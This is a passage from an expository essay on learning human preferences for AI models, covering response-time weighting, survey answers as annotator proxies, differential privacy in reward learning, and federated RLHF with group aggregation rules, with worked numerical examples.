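The most doubtful assumption is that everyone is equally cautious. According to *Age differences in diffusion model parameters*, a meta-analysis, older adults set higher thresholds than young adults, by about 0.7 standard deviations. Echenique and colleagues show that if thresholds vary, their estimate of b moves towards the lowest threshold in the population. The method then treats caution as weak feeling. Suppose it uses a threshold of 1 for everybody, but one group has a drift of 1 and a threshold of 1.5. It would estimate that group's average drift at only about 0.37. If older people disagreed with younger people about care homes, the method could give too little weight to older people, whom the question concerns most.

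Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate threshold for each group that the developer can observe, such as an age group or the users of a particular interface. This would reduce the problem but require personal information that the method was supposed to make unnecessary. It also wouldn't help with differences in caution within a group.

Reading time causes a second difficulty. Psychologists call any time spent on something other than weighing the options non-decision time. If everyone needs an extra 0.1 units (one second if an indifferent person takes ten seconds to decide), the threshold estimate in the earlier example would rise from about 1 to 2.1. Echenique and colleagues give a corrected formula that uses three values of λ and recovers both the threshold and the delay. It assumes the same delay for every answer, but people read at different speeds and chat responses differ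 in length. Older adults' non-decision times were also longer in the meta-analysis, by about 1.7 standard deviations.

For long responses, Echenique and colleagues propose adding a feature for length to the utility formula. This works if people like or dislike length, but it doesn't capture difficulty, because a linear term pushes the drift towards one of the two responses. A pair that is hard to compare should instead have a drift closer to zero, whichever response someone prefers. It might be better to ask people to press a button when they have finished reading and then time the choice, although many will have made up their minds before they press it.

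A voter who is interrupted, for example by a phone call, takes a very long time to answer, and the method gives that vote almost no weight. If interruptions are unrelated to preferences, they shrink the estimated average but don't change its sign. Accidental clicks do much more harm, because the fastest answers get the largest weights and also determine the threshold. If one answer in a hundred were a stray click after 0.05 units (half a second on the ten-second scale), the threshold estimate in the example would fall from 1 to about 0.62. A developer would have to discard implausibly fast answers, and the choice of cut-off could affect the result.

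A habit can also be mistaken for a strong preference. *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* describes how people choose an option more often and faster when their tally starts closer to it. Someone who tends to pick whichever response appears on the left would therefore seem to strongly prefer the responses shown there. Showing the responses in random order should cancel most of this effect.

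Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks hardly fit the model. A user may read an answer, try the code in it and come back an hour later to click, so nobody knows when the decision began. The user also isn't choosing between two responses. The case for response time therefore applies mainly to side-by-side comparisons.

Even if every assumption held, decision speed might not measure what the developer cares about. People can decide instantly about something trivial and agonise over something important. The method puts everyone's utilities on a common scale only by assuming that a quick decision means a large difference in welfare.

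### Ranking comparisons by speed

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, make a weaker assumption. They assume only that, among comparisons by the same person under similar conditions, faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences. They sort each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and train a reward model so that its utility gaps follow the same order. For two comparisons, where s₁ is the predicted gap between the chosen and the rejected response in the faster one and s₂ is the gap in the slower one, training maximises

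e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)

The first factor rewards the model for giving the faster choice a larger gap, and the second is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability of the slower choice. Only the order of the times matters, so the developer doesn't have to estimate a threshold or assume the drift-diffusion model.

The drawback is that the developer must know which comparisons came from the same annotator in order to sort them. Deleting the annotator codes afterwards doesn't remove all the links, because each ranking still links the answers one person gave in it.

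In simulations with artificial response times, the method matched ordinary training with between 61% and 83% of the data. A further test shows why it compares times within one annotator. When simulated annotators worked at different speeds and made their choices according to the drift-diffusion model, the results were as follows:

| Training method | Accuracy on new choices |
|---|---|
| Choices only | 76% |
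| Times ranked within each annotator | 78% |
| Times ranked across all annotators | 70% |

Pooling the annotators' times produced a worse ranking than using their choices alone. When all the annotators worked at the same speed, the two rankings were about equally good. The simulated differences in speed were extreme, often several-fold, and the simulation didn't use Echenique and colleagues' estimator. Still, the result is a warning for any method that relies on unlinked times.

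Kaufmann and colleagues also tested real comparisons of chat responses, from a dataset called MultiPref. It covers 10,461 pairs of responses and 227 annotators, with four judgements per pair. They trained reward models with several side signals and scored them on RewardBench 2, a set of test questions for reward models:

| Side signal | Score |
|---|---|
| None (choices only) | 52.6 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
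| Random order | 47.7 |
| Stated strength, slight or clear | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 |

Response time was no more useful than a random order, even though the researchers only compared times from the same annotator on texts of similar length. They suspect that the annotation procedure caused this, because the recorded time also included rating several qualities and justifying choices. A simpler interface might give better results, but the most relevant evidence so far is negative.

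Some of the gain from agreement may come from having more votes, since the choice-only model learned from one judgement per pair while the agreement signal used all four. Agreement has the advantage of not requiring one person's answers to be linked to each other. But, like a tied vote, it doesn't show whether people are indifferent or firmly divided.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use response times to adapt a model to new types of people. The model reads several comparisons by people with the same preferences, then predicts another choice by someone of that type. The paper proves that the model can keep making errors if it sees only choices, however many, and that adding response times removes the problem. This result depends on the simple network analysed, which has a single layer and combines the examples linearly. If a type's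 choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, ordinary fitting would recover its utilities from enough linked choices without response times. Response times may make adaptation easier here, but they aren't essential, unlike when each person gives a single unlinked answer.

### Could timing reveal who someone is?

A single duration is very weak evidence of who produced it, because almost anybody could have. Under the drift-diffusion model, an indifferent person who takes 10 seconds on average would take less than 3 seconds about a tenth of the time and more than 20 seconds about as often.

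Many response times from the same person reveal more than one does. *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs explain the difficulty* reports that people's thresholds were related across tasks in nearly all the datasets it examined, and that their non-decision times were moderately related in most. If someone's caution and reading speed are fairly stable, a long series of times could serve as a weak signature that helps link two pseudonymous records. Times can also expose feelings that the choices conceal, such as a user's hesitation before rejecting a response about abortion.

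The exact date and time of a click is a greater privacy risk than the duration, because someone could match it against server logs that contain account names. The developer needs only the duration and can delete the date and time. Rounding durations would protect people further, but it would make the timing of fast answers less precise, and the threshold estimate and the largest weights depend on those answers.

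### Survey answers in place of annotator codes

A developer can also ask people a few questions about themselves and store the answers with each vote. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) tested whether such answers could replace annotator codes. In the dataset it used, each annotator rated the offensiveness of about 20 online comments from 0 to 4. The annotators also described their background and answered a short survey about which kinds of sites they used, whether they had seen or been the target of toxic comments, whether they thought such comments were a problem, and how technology affected people's lives.

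Fleisig and colleagues trained a language model to predict each person's rating from the comment and different kinds of information about the person:

| Information about the annotator | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Code | 0.92 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Demographic details | 0.79 |
| Survey answers and demographic details | 0.69 |

A short survey about online life was as useful as a full demographic profile. A model given only the person's race, social media use and whether they considered toxic posts a problem also had an error of 0.79. A developer using this model could avoid asking about sexual orientation or religion, though race is also sensitive in many places.

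Annotator codes may still be useful. The model received each code as text, and language models learn little from arbitrary labels. Fleisig and colleagues note that an earlier system by Gordon and colleagues had an error of 0.61 on the same dataset when it used codes and demographic details, while their own system had an error of 0.80 with the same information.

Survey answers can reveal differences between groups even when votes are unlinked, but the answers have to match the real divisions closely. Suppose a survey question is meant to separate the mild majority from the firm minority, and the developer applies the Bradley-Terry formula to each set of respondents separately. If everybody's answer matches their group, the estimated average utility gap is −0.27, the correct value. If 95% of each group give the matching answer, the estimate is −0.10, and at 80% it is −0.01, which would be hard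 to distinguish from a tie. Survey answers also can't reveal disagreement among people who answer the same way.

Answers that describe people well enough to predict their opinions may also single them out. The dataset didn't include annotator codes, so Fleisig and colleagues created one for each distinct combination of survey and demographic answers. Fewer than 9% of these combinations were shared by more than one annotator. The full set of answers could therefore link a person's ratings almost as well as a code, and it also included their age, race, education, politics and sexual orientation. Fleisig and colleagues warn that such detailed information may make annotators re-identifiable. With only the three most useful questions, each combination covered 31 annotators on average. But the standard deviation was 142, so people with unusual answers might still share their combination with very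 few others.

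## The case for adding privacy noise

Deleting annotator codes or asking people less about themselves protects their privacy but loses useful information. Supporters of privacy noise would rather keep that information and limit what the results can reveal about any one person. A developer might store each annotator's answers under a code, use them to estimate how widely people's values are spread, and add a small random amount to the estimate before anyone else sees it. This hides any one person's effect on the estimate but barely changes an estimate based on thousands of people.

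### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined in 2006, makes this idea precise. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as publishing a noisy count or training a model with noise. Let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

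Pr[M(D) falls in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) falls in S] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means one person's data can change the result less. The δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions, often zero or about one in 100,000.

Suppose an observer wants to know whether someone chose response A or response B. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that when δ is zero, seeing the result can multiply the observer's odds by at most e^ε. At ε = 1 that factor is 2.7, so an observer who starts out 50% sure the person chose A can become at most 73% sure, and one who starts at 10% can reach at most 23%.

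The ε values of results from the same data add up, so two results with ε = 1 have a combined ε of 2. Developers therefore speak of a privacy budget, and each new result uses part of it. Further calculation with a private result doesn't increase ε, provided it doesn't go back to the raw data.

The privacy guarantee doesn't stop people from generalising. If a private survey shows that 95% of a town's residents prefer B, an observer will expect any resident to prefer B, including those who never took part.

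### Who adds the noise and what it protects

In the central model, a trusted data holder collects the true answers and adds noise to the results. *Mean Estimation with User-level Privacy under Data Heterogeneity* (Cummings, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard tool, the Laplace mechanism. The holder works out the most that one person could change the result, divides this by ε, and draws noise from a Laplace distribution with that scale. One person can change a count by at most 1, so at ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, however many people the holder counts.

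In the local model, each person's device adds noise before sending anything. Nobody has to trust the developer, and a thief who breaks into the database finds only noisy answers. *On Computing Pairwise Statistics with Local Differential Privacy* (2024) calls this trust model compelling but notes proven lower limits on the error of local methods. The central model is more accurate but doesn't protect people if someone steals the raw data.

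A guarantee also depends on what counts as "one person's data". Researchers use three definitions:

| Unit of protection | What the noise hides | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| One label | Which response Ana chose on the care-home question | The prompt, the two responses and the pattern of her other choices |
| One record | The prompt, both responses and the choice | The pattern across her other records |
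| One person's whole contribution | Everything Ana submitted | Only what the population as a whole suggests about her |

Protecting only the label makes sense when the developer supplies the prompts, but when users write their own, the text may be the most sensitive part. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a prompt in which a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area with early-onset Parkinson's disease asks about changing medication. Hiding which answer this person preferred would do little to protect their privacy.

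Protecting labels or records individually also gives a weak guarantee to people who contribute many of them. If someone gives 50 answers and the developer protects each one at ε = 1, the guarantee for all of that person's answers together is only ε = 50. This allows an observer's odds to grow by a factor of more than a billion billion, so in practice it guarantees nothing.

### Randomised response

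The simplest local method is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on sensitive topics. The device reports the true answer with probability

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 1, the report is truthful with probability 0.731. If Ana's device reports that she chose A, she can always say that it flipped her answer.

The developer can still estimate the vote share. At ε = 1,

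reported share = 0.269 + 0.462 × true share

If 60% of people choose A, about 54.6% of reports will be for A. The developer subtracts 0.269 and divides by 0.462 to recover the 60%. But the division also multiplies random error by 1/0.462, or about 2.16. Since error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, the developer needs 2.16² ≈ 4.7 times as many people to get the same accuracy as without noise when the vote is close to 50%.

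| ε | Chance that a report is truthful | People needed, compared with no noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 16.7 times |
| 1 | 73% | 4.7 times |
| 3 | 95% | 1.2 times |
| 8 | 99.97% | about the same |

Privacy noise increases the number of people needed by a larger factor when votes are lopsided. If 95% of people choose A, a poll without noise is very accurate, and matching that accuracy at ε = 1 takes about 20 times as many people.

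A developer who forgets the correction will misread the population, because a true majority of 95% appears in the reports as 71%, and flipped answers look like indifference or wavering. With the correction, the method works whether or not people agree, since each reported share corresponds to exactly one true share. Randomised response therefore doesn't change what a developer can recover from unlimited data, but it does mean that recovery takes more data, and for some quantities much more.

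### The cost of measuring disagreement

To measure lasting disagreement, the developer needs two linked answers from each person. The two answers match 63.5% of the time in the 75/25 population and would match 50% of the time if everyone were indifferent, so the developer has to detect a gap of 13.5 percentage points.

If each device adds noise to both answers separately at ε = 1, each flip can turn a match into a mismatch or the reverse. The noise multiplies the gap by 0.462 for each answer, shrinking it from 13.5 points to 2.9. Measuring a gap 4.7 times smaller equally well takes 4.7², or about 22, times as many people. Each person's two answers also have a combined ε of 2. If the developer wants to keep the total at 1, each answer gets only 0.5, and the survey needs about 278 times as many people as it would without noise.

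The device can add much less noise if it compares the two answers itself and sends only a noised yes or no for whether they match. This reply is a single bit, so it needs the same amount of noise as a single answer.

| What the device sends | Total ε | Reported matching rate | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers, without noise | no limit | 63.5% | 400 |
| Both answers, each noised at ε = 1 | 2 | 52.9% | 8,800 |
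| Both answers, each noised at ε = 0.5 | 1 | 50.8% | 111,000 |
| Whether the answers match, noised at ε = 1 | 1 | 56.2% | 1,900 |

The last column shows how many people the developer needs to estimate τ, Saravanan and colleagues' measure of lasting disagreement, with a standard error of about 0.05. These counts apply when the developer already knows the vote share, for example from other people's single answers.

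The same trick becomes more valuable as the number of answers grows. It takes three answers to show which response has the higher average utility in the 75/25 population. Noising each of the three separately at ε = 1 would multiply the number of people needed by about 100, and splitting a total ε of 1 between them would multiply it by about 49,000. Instead, the device could send one noised bit indicating whether the number of A answers was odd. The number would be odd 42% of the time in this population and 58% of the time in its mirror image, where A should win. This approach would again multiply the number of people needed by 4.7. *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (2026) applies a similar principle to rankings, using a person's full ranking of several responses on their own side but releasing only simple labels for training.

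The drawback is that the developer must decide in advance what the device will calculate. If someone later wants to know whether the people who wavered on care homes also wavered on school discipline, they can't find out from the matching bits.

A trusted holder avoids most of these drawbacks. If the holder counts the matches among 400 people and adds Laplace noise at ε = 1, the noise changes the matching rate by about 0.35 percentage points, much less than the 2.5 points of ordinary sampling error. The privacy guarantee covers both of a person's answers, because together they change the count by at most 1. The case for linking a few answers therefore remains almost as strong for anyone who can find a trustworthy holder.

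### Small groups and minority values

The difference between the two models matters most for small groups. Suppose a developer wants to count the members of a minority among a million users, and every device sends a noised answer at ε = 1. The estimated count has a standard error of about 960, whatever the size of the group, compared with about 1.4 for a trusted holder's count. If the group has 1,000 members, the local estimate can't reliably distinguish it from an empty group.

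Learning what a group's members want is also harder than counting them. Suppose the group has 10,000 members, 1% of users, and 80% of them choose B. Each device would have to send two noised bits, one for whether the person is a member and another for whether they are a member who chose B. With a total ε of 1, the estimated share of members who prefer B would have a standard error of about 25 percentage points, so the developer could barely tell whether most of them favoured B. If membership isn't secret, as with a group made up of everyone who uses the service in a certain language, only the vote needs noise, and the standard error falls to about 1 point.

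Adding users makes small groups easier to detect, but slowly. With 100 million people, the standard error of a locally noised count rises to 9,600, but a group of 0.1% has 100,000 members and stands out clearly. The local model can therefore suit a very large service that wants to learn about moderately small groups. For a developer with a few thousand paid annotators, it would hide most minorities completely.

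Even a trusted holder can't report everything about unusual people, because differential privacy is meant to hide a single person with unique needs. For example, someone who wants to protect the worst-off person may ask for the lowest utility in the population. One person's data could move that figure from one end of the scale to the other, so the Laplace mechanism would have to add noise as large as the scale.

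Average utility and spread have a milder form of the same problem. The Laplace mechanism requires a limit on how much each person can contribute, so the developer has to cap extreme utilities. For the population with two small minorities in the care-home table, capping utility gaps at 2 would reduce the measured standard deviation from 2 to 1. The cap takes the most weight from the people with the strongest feelings, even before any noise is added. A higher cap preserves more of their preferences but requires more noise.

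### Private reward learning

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, is the starting point for much of the theory on private training from comparisons. They treat the prompts and responses as public and protect only the choice. Utility is a weighted sum of d features of the response. For n comparisons, they find that privacy adds an error of roughly

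- √(d/n) / (e^ε − 1) in the local model
- a term proportional to 1/(εn) in the central model

Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the error added by privacy noise in the local model and quarters it in the central one. Ordinary sampling error also halves, so privacy noise accounts for a constant share of the total error in the local model and a shrinking share in the central one. Simulations with artificial data produced the same ranking.

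For the local model, Chowdhury and colleagues use randomised response and a training loss that corrects for the flips. A more obvious approach, which builds the flip probability into the Bradley-Terry likelihood, came with a guarantee only when ε was above a threshold that grows with the strength of people's preferences. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) studies training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, as in standard RLHF. It finds that local noise reduces the effective number of comparisons from n to

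n × ((e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1))²

At ε = 1, this is 21% of n, the same factor of 4.7 as for a close vote.

Jiang and colleagues applied label protection to large language models. When someone prefers A to B, DPO pushes the model towards A, and pushes harder if the model favours B. If the model is undecided, the normal push has a strength of 0.5. At ε = 1, their method instead pushes towards A with a strength of 1.08 in 73% of cases, and towards B with the same strength in the other 27%. The average is still 0.5, but nobody who sees a single push can be sure what the person chose. This is mathematically the same as flipping the answer by randomised response and then correcting for the flips. The method needs only a random weight on each training example, so it fits into ordinary training software. The researchers used it on models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and report that it consistently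 beat other private methods.

Protecting whole records usually requires a different tool, DP-SGD, which limits each record's influence on every training step and adds noise to the step. Training the language model itself this way can make it worse than the model the developer started with. Cho and Sun therefore add noise only when training the reward model, then use the reward model to choose among responses from the original language model, which causes no further privacy loss. In a test with HH-RLHF and the small model Gemma-2B-IT, this worked better than existing private methods at every ε they tried.

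All of these methods fit one set of utilities to everyone. Chowdhury and colleagues explicitly assume that a single reward function generated all the choices, as do Cho and Sun. If people actually disagree, correcting for the privacy noise recovers what ordinary training would have learned from the pooled votes, and ordinary training tends to give people with strong preferences too little weight. This problem would exist without the privacy noise, so collecting more private data won't fix it.

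### Protecting everything one person contributes

Randomised response works badly when the developer wants to protect people who give many answers. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) shows that its error grows with the number of answers per person. If someone gives 50 answers under a total ε of 1, each answer gets an ε of 0.02 and is truthful only 50.5% of the time. Even if everyone shares the same preferences, estimating them this way takes about 43 times as many people as asking each person one question at ε = 1.

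The alternative, AUP-RLHF, relies on a trusted holder of the answers. At each training step, the holder averages the changes that each person's answers would make to the model, giving one average per person. If people share the same preferences, these averages lie close together, and more answers per person bring them closer. The holder can then add noise in proportion to the small distance between the averages, rather than to the largest change that any one person could cause.

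This makes the method depend heavily on agreement. It stops if fewer than roughly 80% of pairs of people are close to each other, and if it continues, it always removes anyone who is close to fewer than half of the others. Two equal camps with very different preferences would halt the training, because only half of all pairs would be close. A distinct minority of 10% would let it continue, since 82% of pairs would still be close, but the method would remove every member of the minority as an outlier. How often this would happen with real feedback depends on what distance the developer counts as close. This dependence on agreement follows from the assumption that everyone has the same preferences, and it's a strange property for a method meant to learn human preferences.

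In one test of this level of protection, 1,800 users each contributed 50 comparisons of summaries, and the researchers measured how often the trained model beat its starting point. At ε = 3, it won 39% of the time, so private training made it worse. At ε = 8, it won 63% of the time. But ε = 8 is a weak formal guarantee, because it allows an observer's odds to grow by a factor of nearly 3,000, although real attacks may achieve far less than this limit.

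Earlier theory has the same dependence on agreement. *Learning discrete distributions* (2020) shows that with m answers per person, a suitable method can make the extra cost of privacy √m times smaller than standard methods do. As Cummings and colleagues point out, that work assumes that everyone's answers come from the same distribution. Their own model lets each person have a different probability of saying yes. If p is the average probability and σ² is its variance across people, a person's average over k answers has variance

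p(1 − p)/k + (1 − 1/k) × σ²

If everyone were indifferent and the vote were 50%, people's averages over 50 answers each would have a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. In the 75/25 population, it would be 27 points, and even unlimited answers would only reduce it to 26. Answering more questions doesn't make people who differ more alike, so the noise can't shrink as it would if everyone were indifferent.

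Even so, Cummings and colleagues prove that a trusted holder can protect privacy and still estimate the population average with almost no loss of accuracy when there are enough people. The best estimate uses at most about 1/σ² answers from each person, or 15 in the 75/25 population. *Learning with User-Level Privacy* (2021) reaches the compatible conclusion that, when people differ, adding people always helps more beyond some point than collecting more answers from each person.

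Two of the conditions matter for chat feedback. Most people's preferences must lie fairly close to the average, a condition that fails if a small minority has very different preferences. How much feedback someone gives must be unrelated to what they prefer, which is doubtful for thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The result also covers only the average. The method needs a rough estimate of the variance across people to calculate that average, but it does not estimate the rest of the distribution.

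### When privacy is said to be free

Chen and Tan (2024) write in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* that privacy comes "for free" with enough data. In their method, a trusted data holder adds noise to the vote share of each compared pair, then uses the noisy shares to choose the best response to each prompt. The chance of a wrong choice falls exponentially as the dataset grows, and they prove that the noise doesn't change the order of the exponent once the dataset is large enough.

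The claim is correct but narrower than it sounds. The noise on a vote share has a standard deviation of

√(2 · log(1.25/δ)) / (ε × number of votes on the pair)

With δ at one in 100,000 and ε just under 1, the noise in the vote share is about half a percentage point for a pair with 1,000 votes. Sampling error is about 1.6 points, so the noise hardly matters. With 10 votes, the noise is 48 points, which makes the vote share useless. The two errors are equal at about 94 votes, but a chat service typically gets only one vote per pair.

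Chen and Tan also assume that everyone has the same reward function, and they protect individual choices rather than everything a person contributes. Their result is about picking the response with the highest shared utility. It doesn't cover how utilities vary across people, or how large a minority would pick something else.

### Private learning when people differ

Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, allow for disagreement by assuming that people give different weights to the features of a response. Their method sorts comparisons into clusters, trains a private reward model for each cluster, and uses these models to label new responses to public prompts. A developer can then train on the artificial comparisons as often as needed without using more of the privacy budget.

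To sort the comparisons, the method represents each response as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, subtracts the rejected response's list from the chosen one's, and puts comparisons with similar differences in the same cluster. Because it groups comparisons rather than people, it can't distinguish two opposed camps from an indifferent population any better than other methods that use unlinked votes. The clusters may describe useful styles of preference, but they can't show that different people hold them.

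The method also discards any cluster with too few comparisons, because the total privacy loss depends on the size of the smallest cluster. The artificial data then contain nothing from the discarded cluster. A developer who cares about minority values would have to check what the method discarded, and that check would itself use some of the privacy budget.

The reported results are strong at first sight. The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and had GPT-4o compare its answers with the preferred responses in HH-RLHF:

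| Training data | ε | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real comparisons, no privacy noise | no limit | 38.7% |
| Real comparisons with DP-SGD | 2 | 37.0% |
| Artificial comparisons, imitation of preferred responses only | 2 | 55.2% |
| Artificial comparisons, imitation followed by DPO | 2 | 56.5% |

Most of the improvement came from imitating responses that a capable chat model had written. Learning from the comparisons added only about one percentage point. The win rate rose only from 55.1% at ε = 0.5 to 56.9% at ε = 8. Gao and Yang report that their method kept its advantage when all methods used the same prompts or the same response generator. But in another test, when Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the responses, their method did worse than DP-SGD for two of three trained models. Using several clusters gave better results than using one, which suggests that allowing for different preferences helps,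 but a win rate can't show whether the clusters match the real distribution of values.

In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) study something closer to values in the ordinary sense. They trained models to predict answers to 94 World Values Survey questions on topics such as religion, democracy and gender equality. Before training, they reduced the answers to each question to a single label, such as the median, which removed the disagreement among respondents.

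Of the three ways of adding noise that were compared, randomised response on the labels gave the most accurate predictions at most values of ε, and it did better than DP-SGD. By ε = 9 it was nearly as accurate as training without privacy, but only because almost no noise was left. At that setting, the method would be expected to flip fewer than one of the 1,500 training labels. The privacy guarantee covers one label at a time, so a respondent's protection weakens in proportion to the number of questions they answer.

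Another of the three methods, the exponential mechanism, lets a trusted holder protect individual answers with much less loss of accuracy. It draws the label at random, strongly favouring answers that more people gave. If 510 of 1,000 people say yes and 490 say no, then at ε = 1 the odds of drawing yes are about 22,000 to 1. Each person's answer is well protected, and the label almost always matches the majority view. But the label doesn't show that 490 people said no. If the holder had released two noisy counts instead of one label, it could have reported the split to within a few people at the same ε.

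## The case for keeping feedback on devices or within groups

Privacy noise reduces accuracy least when someone trustworthy holds everybody's answers, but people may not want to trust anyone with them. Federated learning leaves the answers where people gave them. A server sends a model to many participants, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or countries. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back only its changes to the model.

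### One round of training

Suppose three people have each answered ten questions about caring for elderly relatives, choosing safety or independence each time. The shared preference model is a single number, the utility gap in favour of safety. It starts at zero, so it predicts that everyone chooses safety half the time. One round of training has four steps:

1. The server sends the current model to every device.
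2. Each device compares the model's prediction with its owner's answers and works out how to change the model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, with a step size of 1, the change is the owner's share of safety choices minus the predicted share.
3. The device sends this change, called an update, and keeps the answers.
4. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the shared model and sends out the new version.

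| Owner | Chose safety | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 of 10 | +0.3 |
| Ben | 2 of 10 | −0.3 |
| Cara | 5 of 10 | 0 |

Here the average is zero, so the shared model does not change. A real model contains millions of numbers, and devices usually take several training steps before sending back their updates. The standard method, federated averaging, also gives more weight to devices with more data.

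The best argument for keeping feedback on devices is that a device can use its owner's whole history without anyone keeping a central record of it. Developers need to link each person's answers to measure disagreement, but a central database of linked answers puts people at risk of re-identification. A phone could instead store two years of its owner's choices, check how consistent they are and fit a model of that one person. The prompts also stay on the phone, whereas adding noise to the labels leaves the prompts exposed.

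The full benefit requires the assistant to run on the device too, because if it runs on a company's servers, the company receives the conversation anyway. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an on-device set-up in which a small language model on the phone writes two answers to each question and the phone's owner picks one.

### Countries as clients

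The experiments that come closest to values in the ordinary sense have used whole populations as clients. In *PluralLLM*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) trained a small model to predict what share of a group would pick each answer to a survey question. Each client was a group from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys, and its data were that group's answer shares. The model predicts the shares for a new question from a few of the group's other results, so it also works for groups that took no part in training.

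Srewa and colleagues report that the federated model scored about 4% better than a centrally trained one on groups held back for testing. They also report that it converged in 46% fewer rounds (634 compared with 1,180). But each federated round included six passes of local training, while each central round included only one, so the federated model did more training in total.

The same researchers then used these predictors to train chat models. The server's model answers a survey question, and each client scores the answer by how well it matches the predicted opinions of its own group. The server has to combine the scores into one reward. It can take their average, or it can take the minimum, so that only the least satisfied group counts. The researchers also propose an adaptive rule that gives each group a weight proportional to

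e^((1 − h)/0.1)

where h is a running average of the group's past scores. If two groups have averaged 0.8 and 0.6, their weights are 12% and 88%. The combined reward is the logarithm of the average of e^(weight × score). Suppose the two groups give response X scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and response Y scores of 0.6 and 0.5:

| Rule | Reward for X | Reward for Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.60 | 0.55 |
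| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Adaptive, if the second group has scored lower in the past | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Adaptive, if the first group has scored lower in the past | 0.48 | 0.32 |

The adaptive rule favours whichever group the model has served worse so far. When all groups give nearly equal scores, it switches to a plain average.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compares the rules on the language model Gemma-2B, with each country in the Pew surveys as a client. When the model had to predict the share of people choosing each answer, the rules scored nearly the same. When it had to rank the answers and the reward was a position-weighted measure of agreement, the adaptive rule had the highest average score (0.61, against 0.58 for averaging and 0.53 for the minimum). Averaging did slightly better for the worst-served group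 in this test (0.47, against 0.45 for the adaptive rule), although the paper concludes that the adaptive rule protects that group best.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, extended the comparison to three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, using countries again and adding American demographic groups from the OpinionQA dataset. They report that the adaptive rule improved the worst-served group's score by up to 28% over averaging. That largest gain came from one test in which Gemma-2-2B ranked answers for countries, where the lowest score was 0.359 with averaging and 0.461 with the adaptive rule. The same model had scored 0.434 before any training, so averaging had lowered its score and the adaptive rule improved on the original model by only 6%. When the model predicted shares instead, the adaptive rule beat averaging by 4% for the worst-served country. For some models ranking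 answers for American groups, the minimum rule served the worst-off group slightly better than the adaptive rule did. All these scores measure agreement with the predictor's estimates of group opinion, not with new answers from people.

The larger limitation is that the researchers chose the groups in advance, so the fairness measure can miss disagreement within them. If half of every country agreed with Ana and the other half with Ben, every country would report the same 50% split. The fairness measure would be perfect because the scores were equal across countries, even though every country was divided. The privacy benefit also covers only what passes between a group and the server, because someone in each group must already have collected its members' answers.

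Making each person a client would remove this limitation but create a privacy problem. A phone that scored every response the server sent would gradually give the developer a detailed record of its owner's preferences.

### Finding groups among individual clients

Some researchers have tried to discover groups during training. Wu and colleagues used judgments of Reddit post summaries from 53 people, treating each person as a separate client. At intervals, the server sends several candidate preference models to every client, and each client reports how well each model predicts choices held back for testing. The server assigns clients to the models that fit them best, then trains each model on its own group. It forces the groups to be equal in size so that every model gets enough data. With three models, a minority of 10% would therefore share its group with more than twice as many outsiders,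 and the group sizes would not show how common each group's preferences are in the population.

Grouping gave mixed results. Wu and colleagues used the preference models to train a chat model and had an automated judge compare its summaries with human ones. With one type of preference model, the chat model won 87% of the time without grouping and 78% with three groups. With another type, it won 77% without grouping and 84% with grouping. They suggest that this dataset contained little disagreement because the original labellers had met regularly to agree on standards.

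Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, simulated 40 clients who preferred either elementary or doctoral-level answers, and either humorous or serious ones. Two of the four groups had 15 members and two had five. The groups the method found depended on how many candidate models the researchers chose. With four models, it recovered all four groups exactly, but with two, it separated clients only by level and mixed those who preferred humorous answers with those who preferred serious ones.

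They also found that a developer may not need group models to serve people well. In a test with four equal groups, each client started from a shared or group model and trained it briefly on its own data:

| Starting model | Accuracy at first | After ten local training steps |
|---|---|---|
| One model, trained centrally on everyone's data | 50% | 52% |
| A separate central model for each true group | 92% | 91% |
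| One federated model | 50% | 93% |

The federated model initially did no better than chance. Kim and colleagues explain that averaging the clients' models cancels opposite tastes but keeps what they all learned, which is how to tell an elementary answer from a doctoral one. Each device then only has to learn which kind its owner likes. A developer could therefore give people assistants that suit them without learning how their tastes are distributed.

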